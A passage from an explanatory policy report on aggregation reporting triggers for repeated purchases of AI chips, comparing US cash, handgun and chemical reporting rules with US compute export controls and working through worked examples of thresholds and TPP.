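# Reporting triggers for repeated purchases of AI compute by one buyer

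## What a repeated-purchase trigger is and why AI compute is a candidate

An aggregation trigger is a rule that requires a report when transactions attributed to one actor reach a set total within a set period, even though each transaction may be too small to matter by itself. In the United States, for example, a business must file a form with the tax authority when it receives more than $10,000 in cash "in one transaction or in two or more ...". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) quotes that rule while discussing whether governments could track sales of AI chips. Those chips supply AI compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and US rules have counted this compute in some form since 2023.

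A company filling a data center might buy chips as money and supply allow. It orders 600 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, in January, then 800 in March, 500 in April, 900 in June, 700 in August and 500 in September. None of these orders is unusually large, since the US government said in January 2025 that most chip orders were for less than the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. But by the end of September the company has 4,000 chips. They would draw about 5 megawatts before any cooling, based on the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues give for a server with eight H100s.

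Suppose the law requires a report for any single order of 1,000 chips or more. None of this company's orders is that large, so the regulator receives no reports and can't tell from its files whether the company bought any chips.

### The parts of a trigger

A drafter has to specify all seven parts of an aggregation trigger. The last column of the table shows them for the company above, with illustrative figures.

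| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Thing counted | Which goods or services count, and in what unit | H100 chips bought |
| Threshold | The total at which the duty to report begins | 3,000 chips |
| Window | The period over which transactions are added together | The latest 12 months |
| Actor | Whose transactions belong to the same total | The company and its subsidiaries |
| Reporting party | Who files the report | The buyer |
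| Knowledge | What that party must know, or find out, before the duty applies | Its own orders |
| Recipient | Which authority gets the report | A national regulator |

The general form is short:

Report when q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≥ T

Here T is the threshold and the q's are the quantities in every transaction that belongs to one actor and falls inside the window. The company's running total goes from 600 to 1,400, 1,900 and 2,800, and then to 3,500 with the August order, which is the one that sets off the report. (The cash rule begins at "more than" its amount, so a total of exactly $10,000 stays outside it. Small wording, but a drafter has to choose.)

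Changing just one part of the trigger can change whether a report is required. With a window of three calendar months instead of twelve, the company's total never goes above 1,600, so no report is required. Who has to report matters just as much. Suppose the company bought from three sellers: 1,800 from the first in January, April and August, 1,300 from the second in March and September, and 900 from the third in June. If each seller has to report based only on its own sales, none reaches 3,000 and none breaks the rule by not reporting. Only the buyer can add up all six orders without asking anyone else for information.

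The knowledge requirement should be listed separately because it determines how much a seller must find out. If a seller must report only when it actually knows a buyer's total, the duty is easy to comply with and may produce few reports. Extending the duty to what the seller ought to have found out requires it to question its customers. US export regulations take this broader approach, defining "knowledge" to include having reason to know, according to a 2025 memorandum by the law firm Cleary.

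### Chips, clusters and rented compute

An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running a neural network. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google has its own design, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Data center operators mount the chips in servers, often eight to a server, and connect the servers with fast networking equipment. A computing cluster is a set of machines networked so that they can work on one task together. Sastry and colleagues say a cluster's parts can be far apart, but most clusters sit within one large data center because communication over distance reduces efficiency.

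A purchase total shows how many chips a company bought, but those chips form a cluster only if someone networks them. The company in the example would have the same total whether it put all 4,000 chips in one hall or spread them across a dozen offices.

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour from a cloud provider instead of buying them. According to Sastry and colleagues, most AI development happened this way in 2024, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud market outside China. A count of purchases would list these chips under the cloud provider, not the developer using them. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

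### Measuring compute: TPP and the H100-equivalent

Simply counting chips would not work for long because chips differ too much in speed. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Each TPU therefore had about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, but a threshold of "3,000 chips" would count them equally.

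US export rules get round this with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The current definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025); the Bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. In the notation of the rule,

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

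MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher only because its maker quotes the speed for short numbers.

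For the H100, the datasheet from Nvidia gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the faster of the two versions on sale. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data, and the export rule excludes the shortcut. Without it the speed halves to about 990 trillion, and the sum is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same. At 64 bits, its TPP is only about 4,300, based on the 67 trillion operations per second listed on the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. BIS uses the highest result, so an H100 scores more than three times the 4,800 at which BIS places a chip in its most tightly controlled class on TPP alone.

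The figure for a whole shipment is the sum of the TPP of its chips. The US export regulations, in CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy, instruct licence applicants to calculate this sum and call it aggregate TPP. The example company's 4,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 63 million.

Analysts outside government more often use the H100-equivalent, which is easier to picture because it expresses an amount of compute as the number of H100s with the same performance. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) converts from 16-bit speed. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reported the world total in January 2026, and the example company's cluster is a little under 0.03 percent of that total. Neither unit accounts for memory or the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect what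 a cluster can do in practice.

### Reports and licences, purchases and holdings

A duty to report lets the sale go ahead and gives the authority a record of it. If the buyer needs a licence instead, the sale must wait for the authority's approval, which may be refused. This difference affects how low a drafter can set the threshold, because an unnecessary report creates some paperwork, while an unnecessary licence application can delay the buyer by months.

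The US rule in force since 19 November 2026 contains both duties. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will give a company headquartered in China, or in another listed country, access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). For chips going to US-headquartered companies in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, the rule drops the licence requirement if BIS gets a monthly report with the parties, their ultimate parents (the companies at the top of their ownership chains), the product, the quantity and the date. An official could use those reports to add up one buyer's purchases, but the reports are due whatever the total, so they are not an aggregation trigger.

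The other distinction is between a purchase count, which covers what an actor acquired during the window, and a stock trigger, which covers everything the actor holds or controls at a given moment. If the example company buys nothing more, its twelve-month total drops to zero by the following October, but it still holds 4,000 chips. An American rule of January 2025, which BIS has since rescinded, counted purchases. It let suppliers send up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year to any one final recipient without a licence, in any number of shipments, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

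Most AI-specific thresholds have instead counted the operations used to train a single model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two standard examples: 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order and 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act. These thresholds count total operations, whereas TPP measures speed. At full speed, which no real training run reaches, 4,000 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and about 290 days to perform 10²⁶. The same chips could spend those months answering customers' questions and never train a model. A purchase total therefore gives an upper bound on what the buyer could do with its own chips in a given time, but doesn't show what it will do with them.

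### Why governments might watch compute

A 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues makes the fullest early case for regulating AI through compute. It starts from the three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and two users cannot run the same chip at full capacity at once.

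The paper derives four properties of compute from this. Large amounts of compute are detectable, because tens of thousands of chips need a large building and a lot of electricity. In the paper's example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would use more than 25 megawatts. Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever has the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable, since chips come in whole numbers with published specifications. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center GPUs.

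That last figure needs some care now. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data covers six designers, two of them Chinese, and the Broadcom shipments above show how much compute now comes from outside Nvidia. Six is still a small number of companies from which to start a count. Although compute is "quantifiable", the same page says that companies do not disclose exact sales for most chips and periods, so Epoch AI has to infer them from sources such as revenue. Sellers have the numbers in their order books, and a reporting rule would give a regulator some of them.

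Compute is also a candidate because a government can measure it before a system is trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct, but that people often discover what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. A developer that trains on its own hardware has to buy the chips before the training run starts, so a purchase report could arrive earlier than a report on the run.

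Sastry and colleagues discuss a more ambitious scheme, an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer of an advanced AI chip. They worry about what a corrupt or oppressive government might do with the records, ask whether small buyers could be exempt, and suggest that tracking might apply only to certain chips or certain volumes. An aggregation trigger is one way to limit tracking by volume, because buyers below the threshold would not appear in the reports. It would still create a record of who owns the most compute, which Sastry and colleagues worry would be very attractive to spies.

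The main doubt is whether the quantity of compute is a good enough measure of risk. Sastry and colleagues call training compute "only a high-level proxy" for what a model can do, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* makes the general point that thresholds give most weight to what officials can measure, even where the risk lies partly elsewhere. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), algorithmic progress keeps reducing the compute that a given capability requires. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute each time it runs, which is called inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the existing training thresholds attach no obligation to inference, and concludes that they are useful as a first screen but inadequate as a complete system.

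These objections don't apply equally to a purchase trigger. A purchase trigger counts chips bought for inference as well as chips bought for training, so the gap that *Beyond Training* describes is narrower here. But it also produces more reports about harmless buyers. A retailer that recommends products to millions of shoppers may need a great many AI chips, and BIS evidently saw the problem, since its November 2026 rule excludes commercial recommender systems. Algorithmic progress weakens a purchase trigger as much as it weakens a training threshold. If the threshold stays at 3,000 H100s while training methods improve, a buyer just below it can build a more capable model each year without setting off a report.

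## How rules on cash and handguns add up repeated transactions

The cash rule quoted in the previous section applies to ordinary businesses. US banks follow a separate cash rule, and firearms dealers follow a rule on handguns. Both have been in force for decades, so they show how drafters combine several small transactions into one reportable total and what happens to the reports afterwards. Rules on chemicals that can be used to make illegal drugs have a longer window. The table breaks all three down into the seven parts of a trigger.

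| Part | Cash at banks | Handguns | Listed chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing counted | Dollars of cash paid in, or of cash paid out | Pistols and revolvers | Weight or volume of each chemical |
| Threshold | More than $10,000 | Two | A separate amount for each chemical |
| Window | One business day | Any five consecutive business days | One calendar month |
| Actor | The person who makes the transactions, or the person they are for | One buyer without a firearms licence | One customer; for imports, the importer |
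| Reporting party | The bank, including all its US branches | The dealer | The seller, exporter or importer |
| Knowledge | The bank must know that the transactions belong together | No test; the dealer checks its own sales | The firm must have a system to detect one party buying at several of its sites |
| Recipient | The US Treasury | The federal firearms agency and state or local police | The Drug Enforcement Administration |

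### Cash: one bank, one business day

A bank must file a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, whenever a customer pays in, takes out or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash. The fullest review of the system is *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It dates the threshold to 1972 and the duty to add up smaller transactions to 1987. Treasury added that duty because people were splitting up cash transactions to stay under the threshold.

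FinCEN's *Reports of transactions in currency* requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 of cash in, or more than $10,000 of cash out, during one business day. All the bank's US branches count as a single institution.

Suppose a shop owner deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon. The bank has 15 calendar days to report the $11,000 total, according to FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that federal bank examiners use. If she deposits $6,000 and later withdraws $5,000, the bank has nothing to report, because it totals deposits and withdrawals separately. The bank also doesn't add a Tuesday deposit to a Monday one, but it does add a Saturday deposit to Monday's, because the rule treats weekend deposits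 as received on the next business day.

The words "by or on behalf of" mean that a bank has to keep two running totals. One is for the person at the counter, whom banks call the conductor, and the other is for the person whose money it is, the beneficiary. If three employees each deposit $4,000 of their company's takings, none of them has passed $10,000 but the company has. If one bookkeeper deposits $4,000 for each of three unrelated shops, the bookkeeper has passed it and the shops haven't. (For separate companies with the same owner, the starting presumption is that they are independent.)

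The bank has to combine only transactions it knows belong together. Under a Treasury rule of January 1989, reprinted in the Office of Regulatory Activities' *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989), a bank that suspects a connection and deliberately avoids asking counts as knowing. This still seems narrower than the "reason to know" test in the export regulations, because it requires that somebody at the bank actually suspected a connection.

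When a customer makes the first cash deposit of the day, the teller can't know whether another will follow. If nobody records who brought in $3,000 at ten o'clock, the bank can't connect that person with $8,000 at three. GAO interviewed banks and found that they handled this differently under the same rule. Some recorded who conducted every cash transaction, one large bank did so from $500 upwards, and three other large banks did so only above $10,000. The $10,000 reporting threshold therefore led some banks to identify people making transactions of $500 or less. Any aggregation trigger can have this effect, because the reporter has to track small transactions to find the large totals.

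### Handguns: one dealer, five business days

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses US firearms dealers. Under ATF's *Reporting multiple sales or other disposition of pistols and revolvers*, a dealer must file a report on selling two or more handguns, at one time or within any five consecutive business days, to the same person without a federal firearms licence. Sales from one dealer to another therefore don't count. The dealer must send copies of the report to ATF and to the state or local police by close of business on the day it sells the second handgun.

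This window moves with each sale, unlike the bank's business day. In ATF's example, a dealer sells a pistol on Monday and a revolver to the same person on Friday. Friday is the fifth business day, counting Monday as the first, so the dealer reports the sales that day. If the customer buys another handgun the following Monday, the dealer must file again, because the new sale falls within five business days of Friday's.

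In ATF's other example, a shop open Monday to Saturday sells one person a revolver on Monday and another on Saturday. Because Saturday is the sixth business day, the sales fall outside the window and the dealer does not report them.

The example suggests that the count follows the shop's own opening days, in which case the same two dates can give different answers at different shops. If one sale is on a Thursday and another is on the following Wednesday, a dealer who closes for the weekend must report them, because Wednesday is day five. If the shop also opens on Saturdays, Wednesday is day six, so the sales fall outside the window. A drafter who wants the same window for everyone would do better to count calendar days.

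A gun dealer can check for repeat customers more easily than a bank can, because every gun sale already has a form with the buyer's name on it. ATF's *Q&As for the Report of Multiple Sale or Other Disposition* suggests that dealers check the past five days' forms each day. A bank may have to create new records to add up a customer's transactions.

The Q&As concern a parallel report for certain semiautomatic rifles, which has the same five-day window but applies only in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas. Dealers and pawnbrokers there have filed it since August 2011, and manufacturers and importers since October 2024. ATF's *Reporting Multiple Firearms Sales or Other Dispositions* gives the reason as gun trafficking along and across the Mexican border. FinCEN has similarly required more cash reports from a region that concerns it, without changing the rules elsewhere. National Law Review's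 *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order under which cheque cashers, currency exchangers and similar firms in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until 1 March 2027.

### What one reporter cannot see, and the offence of structuring

Both rules make each dealer or bank responsible for reporting, and each counts only the transactions it handled itself. If a person buys one handgun from each of two dealers in the same afternoon, neither dealer's records show a repeat purchase. Likewise, if a customer brings $6,000 in cash to each of two banks, neither bank counts the other's $6,000. The authority can't add up the transactions afterwards from these reports either, because the reports leave out transactions below the threshold.

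For cash, Congress dealt with part of this problem in 1986 by making it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, an offence called structuring. Treasury's 1989 definition, which examiners still use, is deliberately wide. It covers anyone who, to avoid a report, conducts or attempts one or more cash transactions, alone or with others, in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, in any manner. The total need not pass $10,000 at any single institution on any single day, so a customer can commit the offence even though every bank involved has followed the rule and none owed a currency transaction report.

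The only narrow part of the definition is that the person must have acted to evade the reporting requirement. Without that condition, the offence would cover a lot of ordinary business. A restaurant that takes about $7,000 in cash every weekday and deposits it each evening stays below the threshold all year and does nothing wrong. Someone who already has $35,000 in cash and deposits $7,000 each weekday for a week so that the bank won't file a report commits a crime, even though their bank statement for that week looks the same as the restaurant's.

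A prosecutor therefore needs evidence from outside the transaction records that the person had the reporting requirement in mind. Federal investigators told GAO that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew what the threshold was. But the money doesn't have to come from crime. Bank staff described customers who break up a large transaction when they learn about the form because they dislike giving their personal details. This may also count as structuring.

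Banks don't have to add up a customer's cash transactions across several days, and Treasury said in 1989 that they need no separate tracking system for this. But if a bank suspects structuring, it must file a suspicious activity report, a separate form that explains what looked wrong. According to GAO, financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. These reports give the authorities some of the information that the daily count leaves out, but only if the bank's staff or software notices the pattern.

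The text of the handgun rule contains no equivalent clause on splitting purchases.

### Chemicals: totals for a calendar month

The rules for listed chemicals, which have ordinary industrial uses but can also go into illegal drugs, add up transactions over a calendar month. The thresholds are in 21 CFR 1310.04 (eCFR, *Maintenance of records*). Those for the more tightly controlled of the two lists range from 1 gram to 40 kilograms, depending on the chemical. A firm compares the threshold with a single transaction or with the month's running total. Unlike the moving window for handguns, this total resets to zero on the first of each month, so orders placed a few days apart can fall into different totals.

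Under this regulation, a chemical firm with several places of business must "devise a system to detect" any party that buys from more than one of them to avoid the cumulative threshold. The bank rule also combines transactions across branches, but only those the bank knows to be connected, whereas the chemical firm must search for such buyers. For domestic sales of acetone, toluene and one other solvent, the regulation counts each sale by itself instead of using a monthly total. It gives no reason, but a factory that buys solvent every week would presumably keep exceeding a monthly threshold. Some chemicals, including ephedrine and iodine, have no threshold, so every transaction counts whatever its size.

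*Guidance on Reporting Cumulative Threshold Transactions*, written for firms that handle these chemicals, explains which transactions to add together. An exporter keeps a separate total for each chemical and each customer. An importer keeps one total for each chemical, and in the guidance's example, an importer must add up small shipments from three suppliers. Among these rules, only this one combines purchases from different sellers, which works because the buyer does the counting.

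Unlike in the cash and handgun rules, reaching the total also turns the purchases into a "regulated transaction", for which the firm must keep a record and file any reports the regulations require, under eCFR's *Persons required to keep records and file reports*. The first reporting clause, as printed in Drug Enforcement Administration's *21 CFR 1310.05* (2016), covers regulated transactions that are unusual, such as those involving an extraordinary quantity or an uncommon method of payment. The monthly total therefore determines which transactions a firm must record and examine, and under this clause the firm judges which of them to report. This should produce fewer pointless reports than the cash rule, but it relies on the seller to recognise an unusual order and be willing to report a paying customer.

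### How much use the authorities make of cash reports

GAO analysed all of the roughly 167 million currency transaction reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023. It also interviewed officials, banks and industry groups, and surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports, 60 percent of which replied.

Over the ten years, agencies accessed only about 5.4 percent of the reports through FinCEN's search portal. Some agencies also keep copies on their own systems, so GAO combined the two sources for 2023 and found that agencies had accessed less than 3 percent of the ten years' reports during that year. Even among reports from 2014, which had been available the longest, only 7.6 percent had been accessed through the portal by the end of 2023. These figures can overstate or understate how many reports investigators read, because downloading a batch of 5,000 reports counts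 as accessing all of them, while reading a report's summary on the results screen doesn't count as access.

In the survey, an estimated 96 percent of agencies had used the reports between January 2021 and January 2024, and 91 percent considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. The reports can be this useful even though agencies need only 5 percent of them, because investigators mostly use them as a database to search for the name of someone they already suspect. The agencies couldn't have said in advance which reports they would need.

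It is less clear what currency transaction reports add to other sources. About 90 percent of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 percent said this would have been about as efficient. Between 2020 and 2022, the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could trace only about 35 cases a year to a currency transaction report. More recent figures in the IRS's *BSA Impact on Combating Crime* (2026) seem to show that, of the cases that began with a filing, 9.2 percent began with a currency transaction report and 89.3 percent with a suspicious activity report. Yet financial institutions filed 20.5 million currency transaction reports in fiscal year 2024 and only 4.7 million suspicious activity reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). On this evidence, a report triggered by a total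 alone is a much weaker lead than one filed because somebody found the transaction strange.

The strongest counterargument is deterrence. Most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the $10,000 rule and change their behaviour, and many said that this makes the criminals easier to catch in other ways, such as through a suspicious activity report about structuring. If so, part of the benefit of the reports comes from transactions that never produce one, and access figures would not measure it. But GAO's only evidence for this is the agencies' opinion. Only an estimated 13 percent of the agencies track their use of the reports, and very few track results such as convictions.

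The number of reports depends heavily on the threshold. Congress has never tied the $10,000 threshold to inflation, and matching its original purchasing power in 2023 would have taken about $72,880. Annual filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. GAO calculated that a $20,000 threshold would have removed 65 percent of the 2023 reports, and an inflation-adjusted one at least 90 percent. In 2023, investigators accessed 3.4 percent of the reports on transactions above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those below. Raising the threshold would therefore greatly reduce paperwork but do little to separate the useful reports from the rest. IRS investigators told GAO that a higher threshold would seriously harm their work.

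That argument continues. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it regularly for inflation. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that in September 2026 the Treasury Secretary told Congress he was considering higher thresholds and some credit for how long a bank has known its customer.

The rule lets banks stop reporting on certain low-risk customers, but this has done less than hoped to reduce the many filings on supermarkets and petrol stations. Larger banks told GAO that they rarely use the exemptions because documenting one takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. FinCEN estimates that a report takes about eight minutes to file, and GAO used FinCEN's estimate of the total annual cost to calculate an average of $3.40 per report. Several banks gave figures between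 $10 and $81. Even at these higher costs, an exemption may not be worthwhile if it requires an annual review of the customer.

Adding transactions together can make reports harder to use. One large bank found reports that named more than 750 parties, and some investigators complained that such reports mix unrelated transactions and make it difficult to trace the money. Agencies opened 52 percent of the reports with more than 50 parties in 2023, compared with 2.3 percent of all reports. GAO warns against treating this as a sign of quality, since a report with hundreds of names will match more searches whether or not it is useful.

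### What gun tracing shows about multiple-sale reports

There is less evidence on handguns, and it is less direct. When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it to its last known retail sale. The time between that sale and the gun's recovery in a crime is called its "time-to-crime". ATF treats a short time-to-crime as a possible sign of trafficking, particularly if the gun was part of a multiple purchase.

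Repeated gun purchases seem worth watching because traffickers evidently need many guns. Closed ATF trafficking investigations from 2017 to 2021 covered nearly 230,000 firearms in 7,779 cases, or about 30 per case, according to FEDagent's *ATF: Data on Black Market, Straw Purchases, Key to Stopping Illegal Firearm Sales*. About 40 percent came through straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun on behalf of another. A multiple-sale report can draw attention to a straw buyer who keeps returning to the same shop, but it names the straw buyer, not the eventual owner.

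A report about a gun's first buyer, filed on the day of sale, may not help police years later, because the gun may have changed hands several times by then. LAist reports ATF's finding that police recovered 54 percent of traced crime guns more than three years after purchase.

These numbers describe trafficking in general. They don't show how many multiple-sale reports led to an investigation, or how many trafficked guns had previously appeared in one of those reports. The sample is also a problem because, as ATF acknowledges in a disclaimer to its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)*, police don't trace every gun used in crime, and some of the guns they trace weren't used in one. The rifle report might allow a better test because it began in four states in August 2011. A researcher could compare rifles first sold in those states before and after that date with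 rifles sold elsewhere, though other changes along the border would complicate the result. For now, the case for multiple-sale reports is a plausible account of how traffickers buy guns, supported by trace data that weren't collected to test it.

### Many small buyers, few large ones

The cash and handgun rules cover enormous numbers of people, almost all of whom are doing nothing wrong. The market for large amounts of AI compute has far fewer buyers. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, enough for 5,000 owners with 3,000 each, the threshold in the previous section's example. The real number of owners at or above that threshold must have been lower, because the biggest companies have hundreds of thousands of chips each. Even if 5,000 owners each triggered a report every month, the total would be 60,000 a year, or about 0.3 percent of the number of currency transaction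 reports.

GAO's finding that nobody opens most of the cash reports is weak evidence of how a compute trigger would perform, because a compute trigger would produce so few reports that officials could read them all. A detective who searches the cash database usually has a suspect already, whereas an AI regulator may want to learn from the report that a large buyer exists. With so few reports, the regulator could also require more in each one than a bank can supply in eight minutes, such as the buyer's ownership or the location of the chips. But a missing report would do more damage. The cash database is still useful if one bank forgets to file on one restaurant, but a regulator who never hears about one of the largest compute buyers has a badly wrong picture of the market.

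The short windows don't suit compute either. People can deposit cash or buy handguns within hours, but filling a data center takes months, and the orders arrive in stages even when the buyer has no reason to hide them. The company in the previous section ended up with 4,000 chips, but a calendar-month total like the one for chemicals would never have risen above 900, the size of its largest order.

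Those stages would also make a structuring offence harder to enforce. A person with $35,000 in cash has few innocent reasons to deposit it over five days, but a company has several for buying chips in six lots, including its budget, the supplier's backlog and the progress of construction. A prosecutor would have to show that the company split its orders to avoid a report, in a market where almost every large buyer's orders look split. A longer window makes the buyer's purpose less important. Under the previous section's twelve-month trigger, the company has to report whatever its reasons for ordering in stages.

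## United States rules that have counted AI compute since 2023

Since 2023, US rules and proposals have counted AI compute in four main ways: by the size of a cluster, by the chips one recipient gets in a year, by the chips one country gets, and by the compute a data center abroad provides to companies from restricted countries. Only the last is in force, under a rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026. That rule also requires suppliers to report certain shipments every month. The table shows the parts of each main rule's trigger, except who receives the reports, which is always BIS.

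| Part | Proposal, September 2024 | Low-volume exception, January 2025 | Licence trigger, November 2026 | Monthly reports, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing counted | Clusters, by operations per second | TPP of chips received | TPP that a data center abroad provides to companies from restricted countries | Every covered shipment |
| Threshold | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, with networking above 300 gigabits per second | 26.9 million TPP | More than 12 million TPP | None |
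| Window | One quarter, plus plans for the next six months | One calendar year | None | One month |
| Actor | The US person with the cluster | The final recipient | The restricted companies that a data center, or a linked group of them, serves | The US-headquartered recipient |
| Reporting party | The same US person | The recipient, on reaching the maximum | The exporter or the data center, which applies for a licence | The supplier |
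| Knowledge | Its own clusters and plans | Its own deliveries | Presumed if the data center can't or won't answer | The parties and their ultimate parents |
| Status | Never made final | Never enforced, now rescinded | In force | In force |

### Clusters: the 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful AI models and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. The cluster reports would give each cluster's location and computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered clusters of machines in a single data center, joined by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

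In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation to implement this reporting requirement. US persons would have had to notify BIS each quarter if they were acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, or planned to within six months. BIS raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one building. It expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds for models and clusters.

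At the H100's 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, the threshold works out at

10²⁰ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips

A cluster of that size running at full speed would perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for a training run, in just under 12 days. The proposal did not specify a bit length for counting operations. The same chips are twice as fast at 8 bits, so a company that counted 8-bit operations would have reached the cluster threshold with about 50,500 of them. TPP avoids this problem by multiplying operations per second by their bit length.

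The proposal measured the cluster as a whole, so it made no difference how many orders or sellers the chips came from. Its weakness was that it did not add together chips in separate clusters. A company with 60,000 H100s in Ohio and another 60,000 in Texas, without fast enough networking between them, would have had nothing to report. Neither site would have reached the threshold at 16-bit precision, even though the company owned more than enough chips in total.

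The six-month forecast is unusual because the government could have received it before the chips arrived, whereas banks and gun dealers report transactions that have already happened. Construction delays would have made some of the notices wrong, but with so few companies reporting, BIS could have asked them what had changed.

BIS had tested its questions in a pilot survey but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The proposal appears to have gone no further. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry, so it would have covered companies that never shipped a chip abroad. The rules that followed are based on export law.

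### Shipments: the AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into three groups. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), most buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries could buy unlimited chips, while BIS would normally refuse licences for China and other arms-embargoed countries. Suppliers to all other countries needed a licence or a licence exception, and BIS would count the chips they supplied.

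Of these rules, the exception for small buyers came closest to an aggregation trigger for purchases. It set a yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s). Recipients had to tell BIS when they reached the maximum, according to JD Supra, and BIS also wanted notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s).

Suppose the company in the first section, which bought 4,000 H100s in six orders, had been in a country where this exception applied. Its January order of 600 chips would have used 9.5 million TPP, and its March order of 800 would have brought the total to 22.2 million. That would have left room for only 299 more H100s, so its April order of 500 would have needed a licence or a different exception. BIS would also have had notice of both earlier shipments.

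Because the recipient tracked the yearly total, purchases from different sellers counted together, as they do for importers of listed chemicals. BIS could check the recipient's figure against the advance notices, but only larger shipments required them. A recipient could have reached the yearly maximum through many small deliveries without any advance notice, and BIS would then have depended on the recipient to count honestly.

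A second cumulative total applied to buyers in the allied countries. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, an automated summary of the rule, gives 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s) as the threshold for reporting certain large orders to BIS. If the summary is right, the rule required reporting based on a cumulative total even in countries where it set no limit on chips.

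Each country outside the allied group had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Mondaq. A country could get up to twice that by making security commitments to the US government. BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* explains that compute approved under an ordinary licence would count against the host country's allocation. Because BIS issued the licences, it would keep this total, and no seller had to know what the others had shipped.

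A company with a special authorisation for its data centers had a separate allocation, and its chips no longer counted against the country's. Holders of the broadest authorisation also had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq. To check this, a company would have had to count all the controlled chips it held, including those bought years before. Under this rule, a purchase could therefore count toward a recipient's annual total, a country's allocation or a company's worldwide holdings, depending on which permission the buyer was using.

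### Rescission, and the tiers reported in March 2026

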